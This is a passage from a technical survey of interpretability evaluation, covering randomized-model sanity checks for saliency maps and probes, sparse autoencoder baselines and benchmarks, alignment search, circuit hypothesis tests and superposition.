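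## Comparing explanations with those of a randomized model

Unlike deletion and patching tests, which change what a model processes, a randomization test changes the model itself. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so an explanation of what it learned should change or disappear when a researcher replaces the weights with random numbers. If the explanation stays the same, it didn't depend on anything the network learned. The test needs no replacement rule because the input stays intact.

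### Randomizing weights and labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced this test for image classifiers. They computed a saliency map for a trained network and another for a randomized copy, using the same image, and measured how similar the maps were. They randomized the network in three ways:

- Cascading randomization starts at the output layer and works down toward the input, until every weight is random.
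- Layer-by-layer randomization replaces one layer at a time and leaves all the others as they were.
- Label randomization shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them. This network memorizes more than 95 percent of the wrong labels, but does no better than guessing on new images.

If a map of a CT scan looked the same after someone had assigned the diagnoses at random, it could not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

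The networks ranged from small ones for handwritten digits to Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier. Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which produces a coarse map from the gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed because their maps barely changed even when every weight was random. These maps look much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and doesn't use a network.

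For integrated gradients, the result depended on the measure of similarity. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps by rank correlation, with and without the signs of the values, and by two measures of visual structure. After they randomized several blocks of Inception v3, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map. The visual measures and the correlation of absolute values remained high, but the correlation of signed values fell to zero almost immediately.

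This happens because integrated gradients multiply a sum of gradients by the pixel's difference from a baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero whatever the network does. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1. The gradients are (0.3, −0.2, 0.5, −0.4) in the trained network and (−0.6, 0.1, −0.3, 0.5) in the random one, so the products are (0, 0, 0.5, −0.4) and (0, 0, −0.3, 0.5). Both maps highlight the last two pixels, and the rank correlation is 0.78 for the absolute values but −1 for the signed values. The maps therefore show the same object if we look only at which pixels are bright, even though they differ on which pixels count for or against the class.

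### One map can be right for both models

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a trained network and a randomized one can have similar maps because both maps are correct. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a randomized network has little else to respond to. ImageNet photographs often have a single centred object too.

They describe this as confounding. The task determines which network training produces, but also which images the researcher uses for the test. To separate the two, they average over several tasks $t$ that could have produced the same image $x$:

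$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \bigl(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\bigr)\,\Pr(t \mid x)$$

Here $S$ is the saliency map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. A method is insensitive to the model only if the maps agree on all of these tasks.

They then designed tasks for which a trained network should respond to only part of the picture. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one that belonged to a group of five classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for a random one. In another task, they added a rectangle or circle to some digits. The maps highlighted the digit or the added shape, depending on which the network was trained to name.

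The evidence consists of example maps rather than measured similarities, but it is hard to see how guided backpropagation could pick out the espresso if it ignored the weights. The original finding therefore applies to guided backpropagation on ordinary photographs. It still matters to anyone who works with such photographs, because the method's maps give them little idea whether the network has learned anything.

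### The same test on images and text

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran cascading randomization on Inception and on a BERT model that classifies the sentiment of short film reviews. They tested integrated gradients with and without multiplication by the input.

On images, maps computed without multiplying by the input looked random once a few layers were randomized, and their structural similarity to the original maps was about half that of maps computed with the multiplication. On text, the explanations changed completely with or without the multiplication, and their median cosine similarity to the originals was near zero. An embedding has no visible outline that the multiplication could copy into the explanation. A word's score is also a sum over all the coordinates of its embedding, so positive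 and negative contributions tend to cancel.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that explanations of text are more sensitive to randomization than explanations of images. But their main comparison used different similarity measures for text and images. Rank correlation, which they report for both in an appendix, fell to about zero for both. The difference therefore arises mainly because a picture's outline can survive in its saliency map, and a rank correlation with signs does not measure that outline.

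Passing the test proves only that an explanation depends on the weights. A program that seeded a random number generator with the weights and drew a heatmap of noise would pass. Plain gradients also pass, although they did worse than chance in the retraining experiments of Hooker and colleagues. The test can rule out some explanations, but it does not show which of the remaining ones are faithful.

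### Probes and the dead salmon

To test explanations of a language model's internal activations, researchers run the whole explanation method on both the trained model and a randomized one, then compare the scores. They can't check whether an individual explanation has changed, because a direction in the trained model has no counterpart in the randomized one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 neuroscience experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond, because the analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

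The paper reproduces the error with a BERT model whose weights are all random. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and tested for correlations between sentiment and the main directions of variation in each layer. Several correlations were significant at the 5 percent level before correction for multiple testing. For example, 600 such tests would produce about 30 significant results by chance on average, and a standard correction removes them. But a probe trained on the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, and this result needs a different remedy.

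The remedy is to compare the probe's score with its scores on many random models instead of with guessing. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the trained model and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are the scores on $B$ random models, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

If four of 100 random models score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is 5/101, or about 0.05. Twenty random models can be enough to reach significance at the 0.05 level, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

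The researchers applied this test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random models for each:

| What the probe predicts | Trained model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer is better | No layer is significantly better |
| Part of speech of each word | BERT | Every layer is better | Only the middle layers are better |
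| Latitude and longitude of named places | Pythia-160M | Better even before the first layer | The last layers are clearly better |

In the third experiment, the random models kept their trained embeddings. These alone explained about 45 percent of the variance in the coordinates, presumably because pieces of place names hint at a region. After the random layers, the figure fell to about 38 percent. The trained layers made the coordinates only slightly easier to read. The last of them scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, but random models differ so little from one another that even a modest improvement can be many standard deviations.

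### Why an untrained transformer carries information

A random model can't understand a film review, but it also doesn't erase it. At initialization, each entry in the vocabulary has its own random embedding, and "superb" gets the same one every time. Let $e_w$ be the embedding of word $w$ and $c_w$ the number of times it occurs in a review of $n$ words. The average embedding is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_w c_w e_w$, and a linear probe $v$ applied to it gives

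$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_w c_w\,(v^\top e_w)$$

This is a weighted word count, so the probe can classify many reviews by learning a $v$ that gives "superb" a positive weight and "dreadful" a negative one. Later layers add their random outputs to the residual stream without overwriting the embeddings.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove more generally that, ignoring rounding, an untrained transformer almost surely gives different inputs different activations in every layer. The activations therefore retain all the information in the text, although it may be hard to extract. A trained model may discard details it doesn't need, so a random model can sometimes score higher.

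A probe can score well on a random model because the text, the architecture and the probe itself contribute to the score even when the model has learned nothing. The difference between the trained and random models' scores is therefore a better estimate of what training added than the trained model's score alone. If the difference is small, the probe could have obtained most of the information from the words, though the trained model may still contain it.

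### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large set. To find out what a latent represents, researchers often have a language model read passages that activate it and write a short description. They then test the description by giving a language model more passages with some tokens marked and asking whether the marked tokens fit the description.

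Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the activations of five versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- a model with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
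- the same, but with the trained embeddings;
- a control in which a token gets a new random embedding every time it occurs.

Each autoencoder was trained on 100 million tokens, and Llama 3.1 70B described and tested 100 of its latents. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The random versions of the smallest model scored lower than the trained one, which agrees with an earlier study of one-layer transformers. Autoencoders had also found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones.

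The control explains much of this result. Unlike the other versions, it has no consistent token embeddings, so its latents cannot learn to detect particular words. Latents in the random models mostly detected particular words. One responded to "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. Such a latent is easy to describe, but the network didn't need training to produce it.

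Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy increased from layer to layer, but in randomized models it generally stayed low. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many tokens and still had accurate descriptions. The autoencoders had therefore found something that training produced, but the average description score did not show this.

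Random layers can also preserve the structure that an autoencoder looks for. Suppose an activation is $x = Dz + \epsilon$, where $z$ lists many possible features, only a few of which are present, the columns of $D$ are their directions, and $\epsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\epsilon$$

The same few features are present, and only their directions have changed. In small simulations, random networks with non-linear steps made some data easier to rewrite as a sum of a few directions. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving or creating such structure matters more in transformers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a different control, which keeps the trained model and freezes parts of the autoencoder at random values.

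### Alignment maps that do the work themselves

Like probing, distributed alignment search (DAS) can succeed on random models, even though it relies on patching, which tests whether a model uses information rather than whether the information is present. Researchers measure the success of DAS by interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of patches after which the network gives the answer that a proposed algorithm predicts.

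DAS normally uses linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues allow any reversible map $\phi$. They transform the activations of two inputs with $\phi$, swap the part that supposedly represents a variable of the algorithm, and transform the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. They prove that a map with perfect accuracy exists for essentially any network and any algorithm that solve the same task. The main conditions are that different inputs have different activations and that every layer can be set to values that produce any desired answer.

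Roughly, the proof works because each activation identifies its input. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore do the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. It can identify both inputs from their activations, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and choose an activation that makes the network give that answer.

Such maps can also be learned in practice. One yes-or-no task was to decide whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. A flexible map reached over 80 percent accuracy on a small random network. The other task was indirect object identification, with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm stores only whether the first or the second person named is the giver. Flexible maps reached 100 percent accuracy on random models of every size, although those models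 cannot do the task.

The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. The most flexible map had near-perfect accuracy both before and after that point, so its accuracy did not show when the model learned the task. Linear maps became more accurate roughly as the model did. This is a good practical reason to prefer linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues found no formal justification for preferring them, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model.

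The flexible maps also worked on new sentences with familiar names, but failed on sentences with names that had not appeared in training. Testing a map either on new names or on a random model would have exposed the problem here.

### Choosing the null model

A randomized model used for comparison is a null model, meaning one that lacks whatever the explanation is supposed to describe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several kinds, which answer different questions:

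| Null model | Question it helps answer |
| --- | --- |
| All weights random | Does the result require any training? |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | Do the layers add to what the separate words reveal? |
| One random block in a trained model | Does the result depend on this block? |
| Randomly rotated activations | Is the result specific to individual neurons? |
| A partly trained model | Did the result appear early or late in training? |
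| Shuffled labels | Would the method find a pattern in noise? |

An unsuitable null can make the test meaningless. For example, rotating the activations preserves all linear information, so an ordinary linear probe should score about the same before and after. The choice of random weights also affects the comparison. Heap and colleagues found that random weights with the same scale as the trained ones gave results closer to the trained model's than the original untrained weights did. A researcher who used only the untrained weights would have found a larger difference and might have attributed it all to learning, although part of it came from the scale of the weights.

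### Several explanations can fit equally well

Some failures remain even with a well-chosen null model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes estimation error from non-identifiability. Larger samples and better statistics reduce estimation error, which comes from limited data, random seeds or uncorrected tests. More data of the same kind doesn't help when an explanation is non-identifiable, meaning that incompatible alternatives fit the data equally well.

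The paper gives the example of a network with two internal units, A and B. Each copies an input $X$, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If the units outside a circuit are set to zero, a circuit containing only A, only B, or both reproduces the output on every input. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, and because the network is symmetrical, nothing about it can break the tie.

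A different experiment can separate the candidate circuits. If a researcher sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both units remains. This is easy with two units, but in a large model nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

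Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed that trained networks have the same problem. They used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many different circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. They also proposed two different algorithms and found perfect matches for both, each in more than one place.

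Comparison with a random network would not have exposed this ambiguity. All of these explanations describe a network that has learned the task, so several of them could outperform the same null model. Méloux and colleagues point out that the ambiguity may be acceptable to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. It is a more serious problem for anyone who claims to have found *the* algorithm.

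### Hypothesis tests for circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* randomizes the explanation instead of the model. Its three strictest tests use these hypotheses:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the performance of the rest should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
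- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant edge.

The third test needs examples of irrelevant edges, which nobody can identify in advance. The researchers therefore add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the path's edges, and record how much performance changes. Repeating this shows how large a change to expect from removing an edge that presumably does nothing.

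| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two circuits written by hand into a model | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year ("greater than") | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit passes these tests unless the data provide enough evidence against it, so a pass may only mean that the sample was small. But a very large sample could make a circuit fail because of a trivial difference. The failures are more informative than the passes, especially when combined with the size of the difference. A circuit such as the indirect-object one can be a useful approximation and still fail a test of equivalence.

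A circuit passes a more lenient test if it matches the model better than, say, 90 percent of random circuits do. This test is the counterpart of comparing an attribution with random pixels or words, and its difficulty depends on how the researcher draws the random circuits. The published circuits are far from random. But a random circuit will often omit a component that the task needs, so even a circuit with many unnecessary edges can beat most random ones.

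## Superposition and the choice of unit to test

To run a deletion test inside a language model, a researcher must choose what to delete, because the model's internals don't come divided into units the way images come divided into pixels and texts into words. The researcher can ablate an attention head, a single neuron or a direction in activation space, and each choice is a guess about which parts of the model do separate jobs. If the guess is wrong, the test can mislead even with a good replacement rule and a fair random baseline.

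The most obvious small unit is the neuron, a single number in a layer's activation. Some neurons in image models respond to one recognizable thing, such as a curve or a dog's snout. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models, where many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They use "feature" to mean a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a text is in French. If only a few features are present at a time, a layer can store more features than it has dimensions. This is called superposition, and it forces features to share neurons.

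### Three features on two neurons

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give an example with three colours and two neurons. Each colour has its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two. Red lies along the first neuron, at (1, 0), while green and blue are at about (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activation is the sum of the colours present. If their amounts are $r$, $g$ and $b$, the two neurons have the values

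$$h_1 = r - \frac{g+b}{2}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\,(g-b)$$

A later layer can measure how much green an activation contains by taking the dot product of the activation with green's direction. If only green is present, in an amount of 1, the activation is (−0.5, 0.87). The dot products are then 1 for green and −0.5 each for red and blue, and a ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Two neurons can therefore store three features without confusion, at least when only one is present.

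Suppose we ablate one neuron by setting it to zero. Before the ablation, each colour had a reading of 1 when it was the only one present. The table gives these single-colour readings after the ablation.

| Colour present | Activation | Reading without neuron 1 | Reading without neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Green | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Blue | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0.75 | 0.25 |

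Neither ablation deletes exactly one colour. Without neuron 1, red disappears, but green and blue also lose a quarter of their readings. Without neuron 2, green and blue both produce the activation (−0.5, 0), so the rest of the network receives the same input for both. Removing a neuron either erases red or leaves it intact only because red's direction lies along the first neuron. If we rotate all three directions by 45 degrees, zeroing the first neuron leaves 50 percent of red, 7 percent of green and 93 percent of blue. From a change in the network's output, we could then conclude that the neuron matters, but not which colour the network was using.

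Deleting a direction works better than deleting a neuron, but it can still alter other features. When red and green are both present in an amount of 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). Removing everything along green's direction leaves (0.75, 0.43) instead of red alone, which is (1, 0), because the two directions overlap. Subtracting exactly one unit of green leaves (1, 0), so a clean ablation needs both the right direction and the right amount.

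The activation does not always determine the amounts. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that a dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink (1, 2/3, 2/3) produce the same activation. The ambiguity disappears if at most two colours can be present at once. This is why sparsity, meaning that most features are absent most of the time, matters so much in this theory.

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements on their own. They trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, and at 90 percent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They caution that it is unclear how much of this carries over to real models. But large models have more room to store features this way, because the number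 of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The case for testing single coordinates is even weaker in the residual stream. One could rotate all its vectors and adjust the neighbouring weights to compensate, and the model would behave identically, so there is no reason to expect a feature to line up with a coordinate.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to find both the directions and the amounts from a large collection of activations. It has an encoder, which computes the amounts $z$, and a decoder, which adds up the directions in those amounts:

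$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions of the latents. Training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1\,\bigr]$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes the sum of the amounts, which pushes most of them to zero. Other designs control sparsity more directly. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest amounts, BatchTopK applies a similar limit across a batch of activations, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used autoencoders with 73,728 latents, 80 to 320 of them active at a time, to reconstruct activations of 2,304 numbers from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model.

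This objective depends only on the activations, not on what later layers do with them. The latents are therefore candidate units, and a low training loss doesn't confirm that the model uses them.

The encoder's task is also difficult because it must compute every amount in one linear step followed by a ReLU or a similar cutoff. In the three-colour example, no such step can return 1 for red in all three of the cases "red", "red and green" and "red and blue" without also returning a nonzero amount for red when it is absent. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, measured the effect of this limit on artificial data by keeping a trained autoencoder's directions fixed and searching for the best amounts separately for each activation. In their easiest setting, this raised the correlation with the true amounts from 0.83 to 0.98.

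### Editing an imperfect copy

Replacing an activation with its reconstruction is itself an intervention, because the reconstruction is inexact and the later layers receive something the original model did not compute. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) therefore treats the result as a "proxy" for the model. Suppose that the logit of the right answer is 5 in the original model, 4 with the reconstruction in place, and 3.5 when a researcher also sets one latent to zero. Comparing 3.5 with 5 would attribute a drop of 1.5 to the latent, although the reconstruction caused two thirds of it. Hooker and colleagues worried that deleting pixels could similarly confuse the effect of damaging the input with the effect of removing information.

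Researchers can avoid it by adding the error $e = x - \hat{x}$ back. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) do this in *Steering LLMs?* whenever they change the value of a latent. The ablations in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) instead subtract the latent's contribution, $z_j d_j$, from the original activation. The two methods are equivalent for an ablation at a single layer, since $(\hat{x} - z_j d_j) + e = x - z_j d_j$.

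The error then passes through the test unexplained, and it may contain information that the model needs. Circuits that span several layers add another complication. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) computes each layer's error on the clean input and holds it fixed, so that inserting the autoencoders doesn't change the model's output. But ablating a latent in an early layer then can't change the errors in later layers, although it could have changed the corresponding part of the original activations.

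Neurons are still worth testing despite superposition, partly because they have no reconstruction error. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues in their defense that circuits built from neurons can be sparse too. The MIB benchmark compares neurons with learned features on the same tasks.

### How researchers score an autoencoder

Nobody has a list of a real model's features, so researchers rely on indirect scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examines those in SAEBench, the standard collection of tests. The main ones work like this:

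| Score | Procedure |
| --- | --- |
| Sparse probing | Predict a concept, such as the language of a text, from the one or few latents most closely related to it |
| Automated labels | Have one language model describe what activates a latent, and another predict from the description where it will be active |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Ablate the latents that matter most for recognizing one profession, and check that a probe for that profession suffers more than probes for other professions |
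| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a probe on data where gender gives away profession, ablate the latents related to gender, and measure how much of the resulting bias disappears |
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | Change one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, and check that other facts about it stay the same |

TPP and SCR are deletion tests with latents as the units. Researchers also report the explained variance, which compares the reconstruction error with the spread of the activations:

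$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|_2^2}$$

It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always returns the average activation.

### Good reconstructions from the wrong directions

With artificial data, researchers can compare the directions an autoencoder learns with the true ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them, in random amounts. To match the data, the autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once. A latent counted as recovering a true feature if the cosine similarity between their directions was above 0.8.

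In one version, every feature was equally common. BatchTopK explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. JumpReLU and Matryoshka, a design with nested sets of latents, did about as badly, while TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features. In the more realistic version, a few features were common and most were rare. All four designs explained 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

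Explained variance is therefore a poor guide to whether the units are right. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, many combinations of 20 wrong directions would presumably come close to a given activation.

However, this dataset has many active features for its number of neurons. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, for suitable sets of directions, a simple decoder can usually identify the active features if there are at most on the order of $d/\log n$ of them, where $d$ is the number of neurons and $n$ the number of features. Here $d/\log n$ is about 12, and 20 features are active. The comparison is rough because the formula leaves out a constant factor, and TopK's success in the first version shows that the directions were learnable.

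Choi and colleagues used less crowded data, with 768 dimensions and about 60 features active at once. With 3,072 equally common features, the directions TopK found had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true ones. With 12,288 features, the similarity fell to 0.18, even though no more were active at once. Recovery also got worse as the features' frequencies became more unequal. Nobody knows which of these settings resembles a real language model, so we can't assume that either the successes or the failures would carry over to one.

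Their own method, ConSDL, drops the encoder and searches for the best amounts for every activation throughout training. It also recalculates the amounts without the sparsity penalty, which would otherwise make them too small, and penalizes near-duplicate directions among latents that are active together. It recovered the directions and amounts almost perfectly in all 16 settings. The activations in this data therefore contained enough information to find the features, but the usual autoencoders failed to use it.

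### Frozen random baselines

The second half of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* asks whether the usual scores would expose an autoencoder that had been prevented from learning properly. The researchers trained three restricted versions on activations from real language models:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions are random and fixed, and the encoder learns when to use each one.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction starts at random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. The encoder learns freely.
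- With a frozen encoder, random weights largely determine which inputs activate each latent. The thresholds and the decoder's directions are learned.

These are the results for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 latents active at a time:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
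| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The paper's headline figures compare the trained autoencoder with the best baseline on each score. The baselines scored 0.87 against the trained autoencoder's 0.90 on automated labels, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The probing figure came from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen decoder, and no single baseline came close on every score. Across two models and several layers, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

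The baselines are also less random than the word "frozen" implies. A soft-frozen latent must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, but it can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with almost any target, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. By comparison, two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The researchers correctly calculate that a soft-frozen latent has almost no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with an arbitrary true direction, but partial alignment may be enough to edit a fact. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, but even that limit allows a similarity of about 0.31 with a target.

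The frozen decoder also benefits from a fully trained encoder. In the version reported above, the researchers drew its random directions to match the covariance of real activations, so the directions already reflected the data. The frozen encoder produces tens of thousands of random activation patterns, so a few will match a concept such as "French" by chance, and the probing test picks out the best.

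Another weakness of causal editing is that an edit that does nothing still scores about 0.5. The score averages the success rate for changing the intended fact, where such an edit always fails, and the success rate for leaving other facts alone, where it always succeeds. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen autoencoder explained none of the variance and its probes did no better than guessing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, close to the fully trained version's 0.527. A near tie around 0.5 mostly means that neither autoencoder could edit the facts. The results from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where the trained version scored 0.72, are more informative.

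I think the experiment shows that a good score isn't enough to validate the learned directions. It doesn't show that trained autoencoders are no better than random ones, and the researchers say their findings are not grounds for rejecting the method. Heap and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about automated labels by randomizing the language model instead of the autoencoder.

### An audit of the scores

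Chanin tested whether the scores improve as an autoencoder trains, as a reasonable score should. Chanin trained four autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens and scored each at 28 points during training. TPP and SCR both fell during training when the test ablated 500 latents. SCR also fell at its standard setting of 10 latents for two of the four autoencoders. Someone who relied on these scores to decide when to stop training would stop before the autoencoder had learned much.

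Chanin compared SCR and TPP with the true quality of 35 autoencoders on artificial data with 16,384 known features. At the standard setting, TPP had almost no correlation with how well the directions matched the true ones (rank correlation −0.03). SCR had a correlation of 0.65 at 10 latents but −0.64 at 500, so at 500 better autoencoders tended to score lower. Even at 10 latents, 11 of the 35 autoencoders scored higher than a perfect one built from the true features, probably because a perfect autoencoder needs few latents to represent gender, so ablating many more destroys unrelated information. Chanin recommends against using either score.

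Some scores are also noisy. Chanin evaluated one fixed autoencoder five times with different random seeds and calculated how much two single-run scores must differ for the difference to be meaningful. For probing with one latent, the threshold was 0.035, which is larger than the gap between 0.72 and 0.69 in the frozen-baseline experiment. The comparison is rough because the autoencoders differ and that experiment averaged three seeds, but small gaps on this test are weak evidence. TPP scores at the standard setting varied by 39 percent of their mean.

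Chanin's two controls reveal a different problem. One shuffles the decoder, so each latent is active at the same times but has another latent's direction. The other uses random weights and sets the threshold so that the usual number of latents is active.

| Score | Intact | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
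| Automated labels | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Probing and automated labels don't detect the shuffling because they use only the encoder. An autoencoder could score excellently on both and still be useless for ablation, since every ablation would subtract the wrong direction. Random weights lower these scores but can still reach 0.74 on a probing test, which looks respectable to anyone who doesn't know that baseline.

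The most reliable score overall was sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and tunes its probes by cross-validation. Differences as small as 0.004 to 0.008 were meaningful. The score separated very different designs well but distinguished variants of the same design poorly, and as the table shows, it can't detect a shuffled decoder. Causal editing can, so anyone who wants to ablate latents needs that score too.

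### Finding concepts nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that an autoencoder might be useful even if its latents are not the model's true features. They distinguish two kinds of task. Autoencoders have done badly on the first kind, where the researcher already knows the concept and wants to detect it or make the model write about it. On the 113 classification tasks that sae-probes later adopted, classifiers trained on latents did not beat classifiers trained directly on the activations. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering a model toward a chosen concept, prompting and fine-tuning both did better than autoencoders. After results like these, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in 2025 that it would give autoencoders lower priority.

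In the second kind of task, the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for. They might ask which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it, or what a model represents after writing the first line of a poem. A probe needs a candidate concept, but an autoencoder supplies thousands of candidates, which the researcher can then check by other means. The successes that Peng and colleagues cite come from tasks of this kind.

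This seems a sound defence of using autoencoders to generate hypotheses, but a weaker defence of using latents as the units in a deletion test. If a latent leads researchers to guess that surprise predicts clicks, they can check the guess on new headlines, and it doesn't matter how they arrived at it. But an ablation can show that the model uses "surprise" only if the latent matches something in the model.

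Autoencoders' results on known concepts have also improved somewhat. Jørgensen and Hansen matched latents in Gemma 2 to the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the best matches among latents that appeared able to influence the output, and chose a separate steering strength for each. Steering then came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, on the AxBench measures, but still did worse than prompting. This suggests that poor labels and poor selection of latents caused part of the earlier failure. But the method needs labelled data, which an autoencoder was supposed to make unnecessary, and the result applies only to concepts for which they found a good latent.

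### Features that persist

If latents correspond to real features, different autoencoders trained on the same model should find many of the same ones. An earlier study that Chanin cites found that only about 30 percent of features were shared when the random seed changed. Choi and colleagues tested ConSDL on two vision models and two small language models. Matched directions from different seeds had an average similarity of 0.84, which was 17.6 percent above the average of six standard designs but only 1.9 percent above the best. The gain over the best standard design was larger for the amounts, which had a correlation of 0.78, or 13.3 percent higher.

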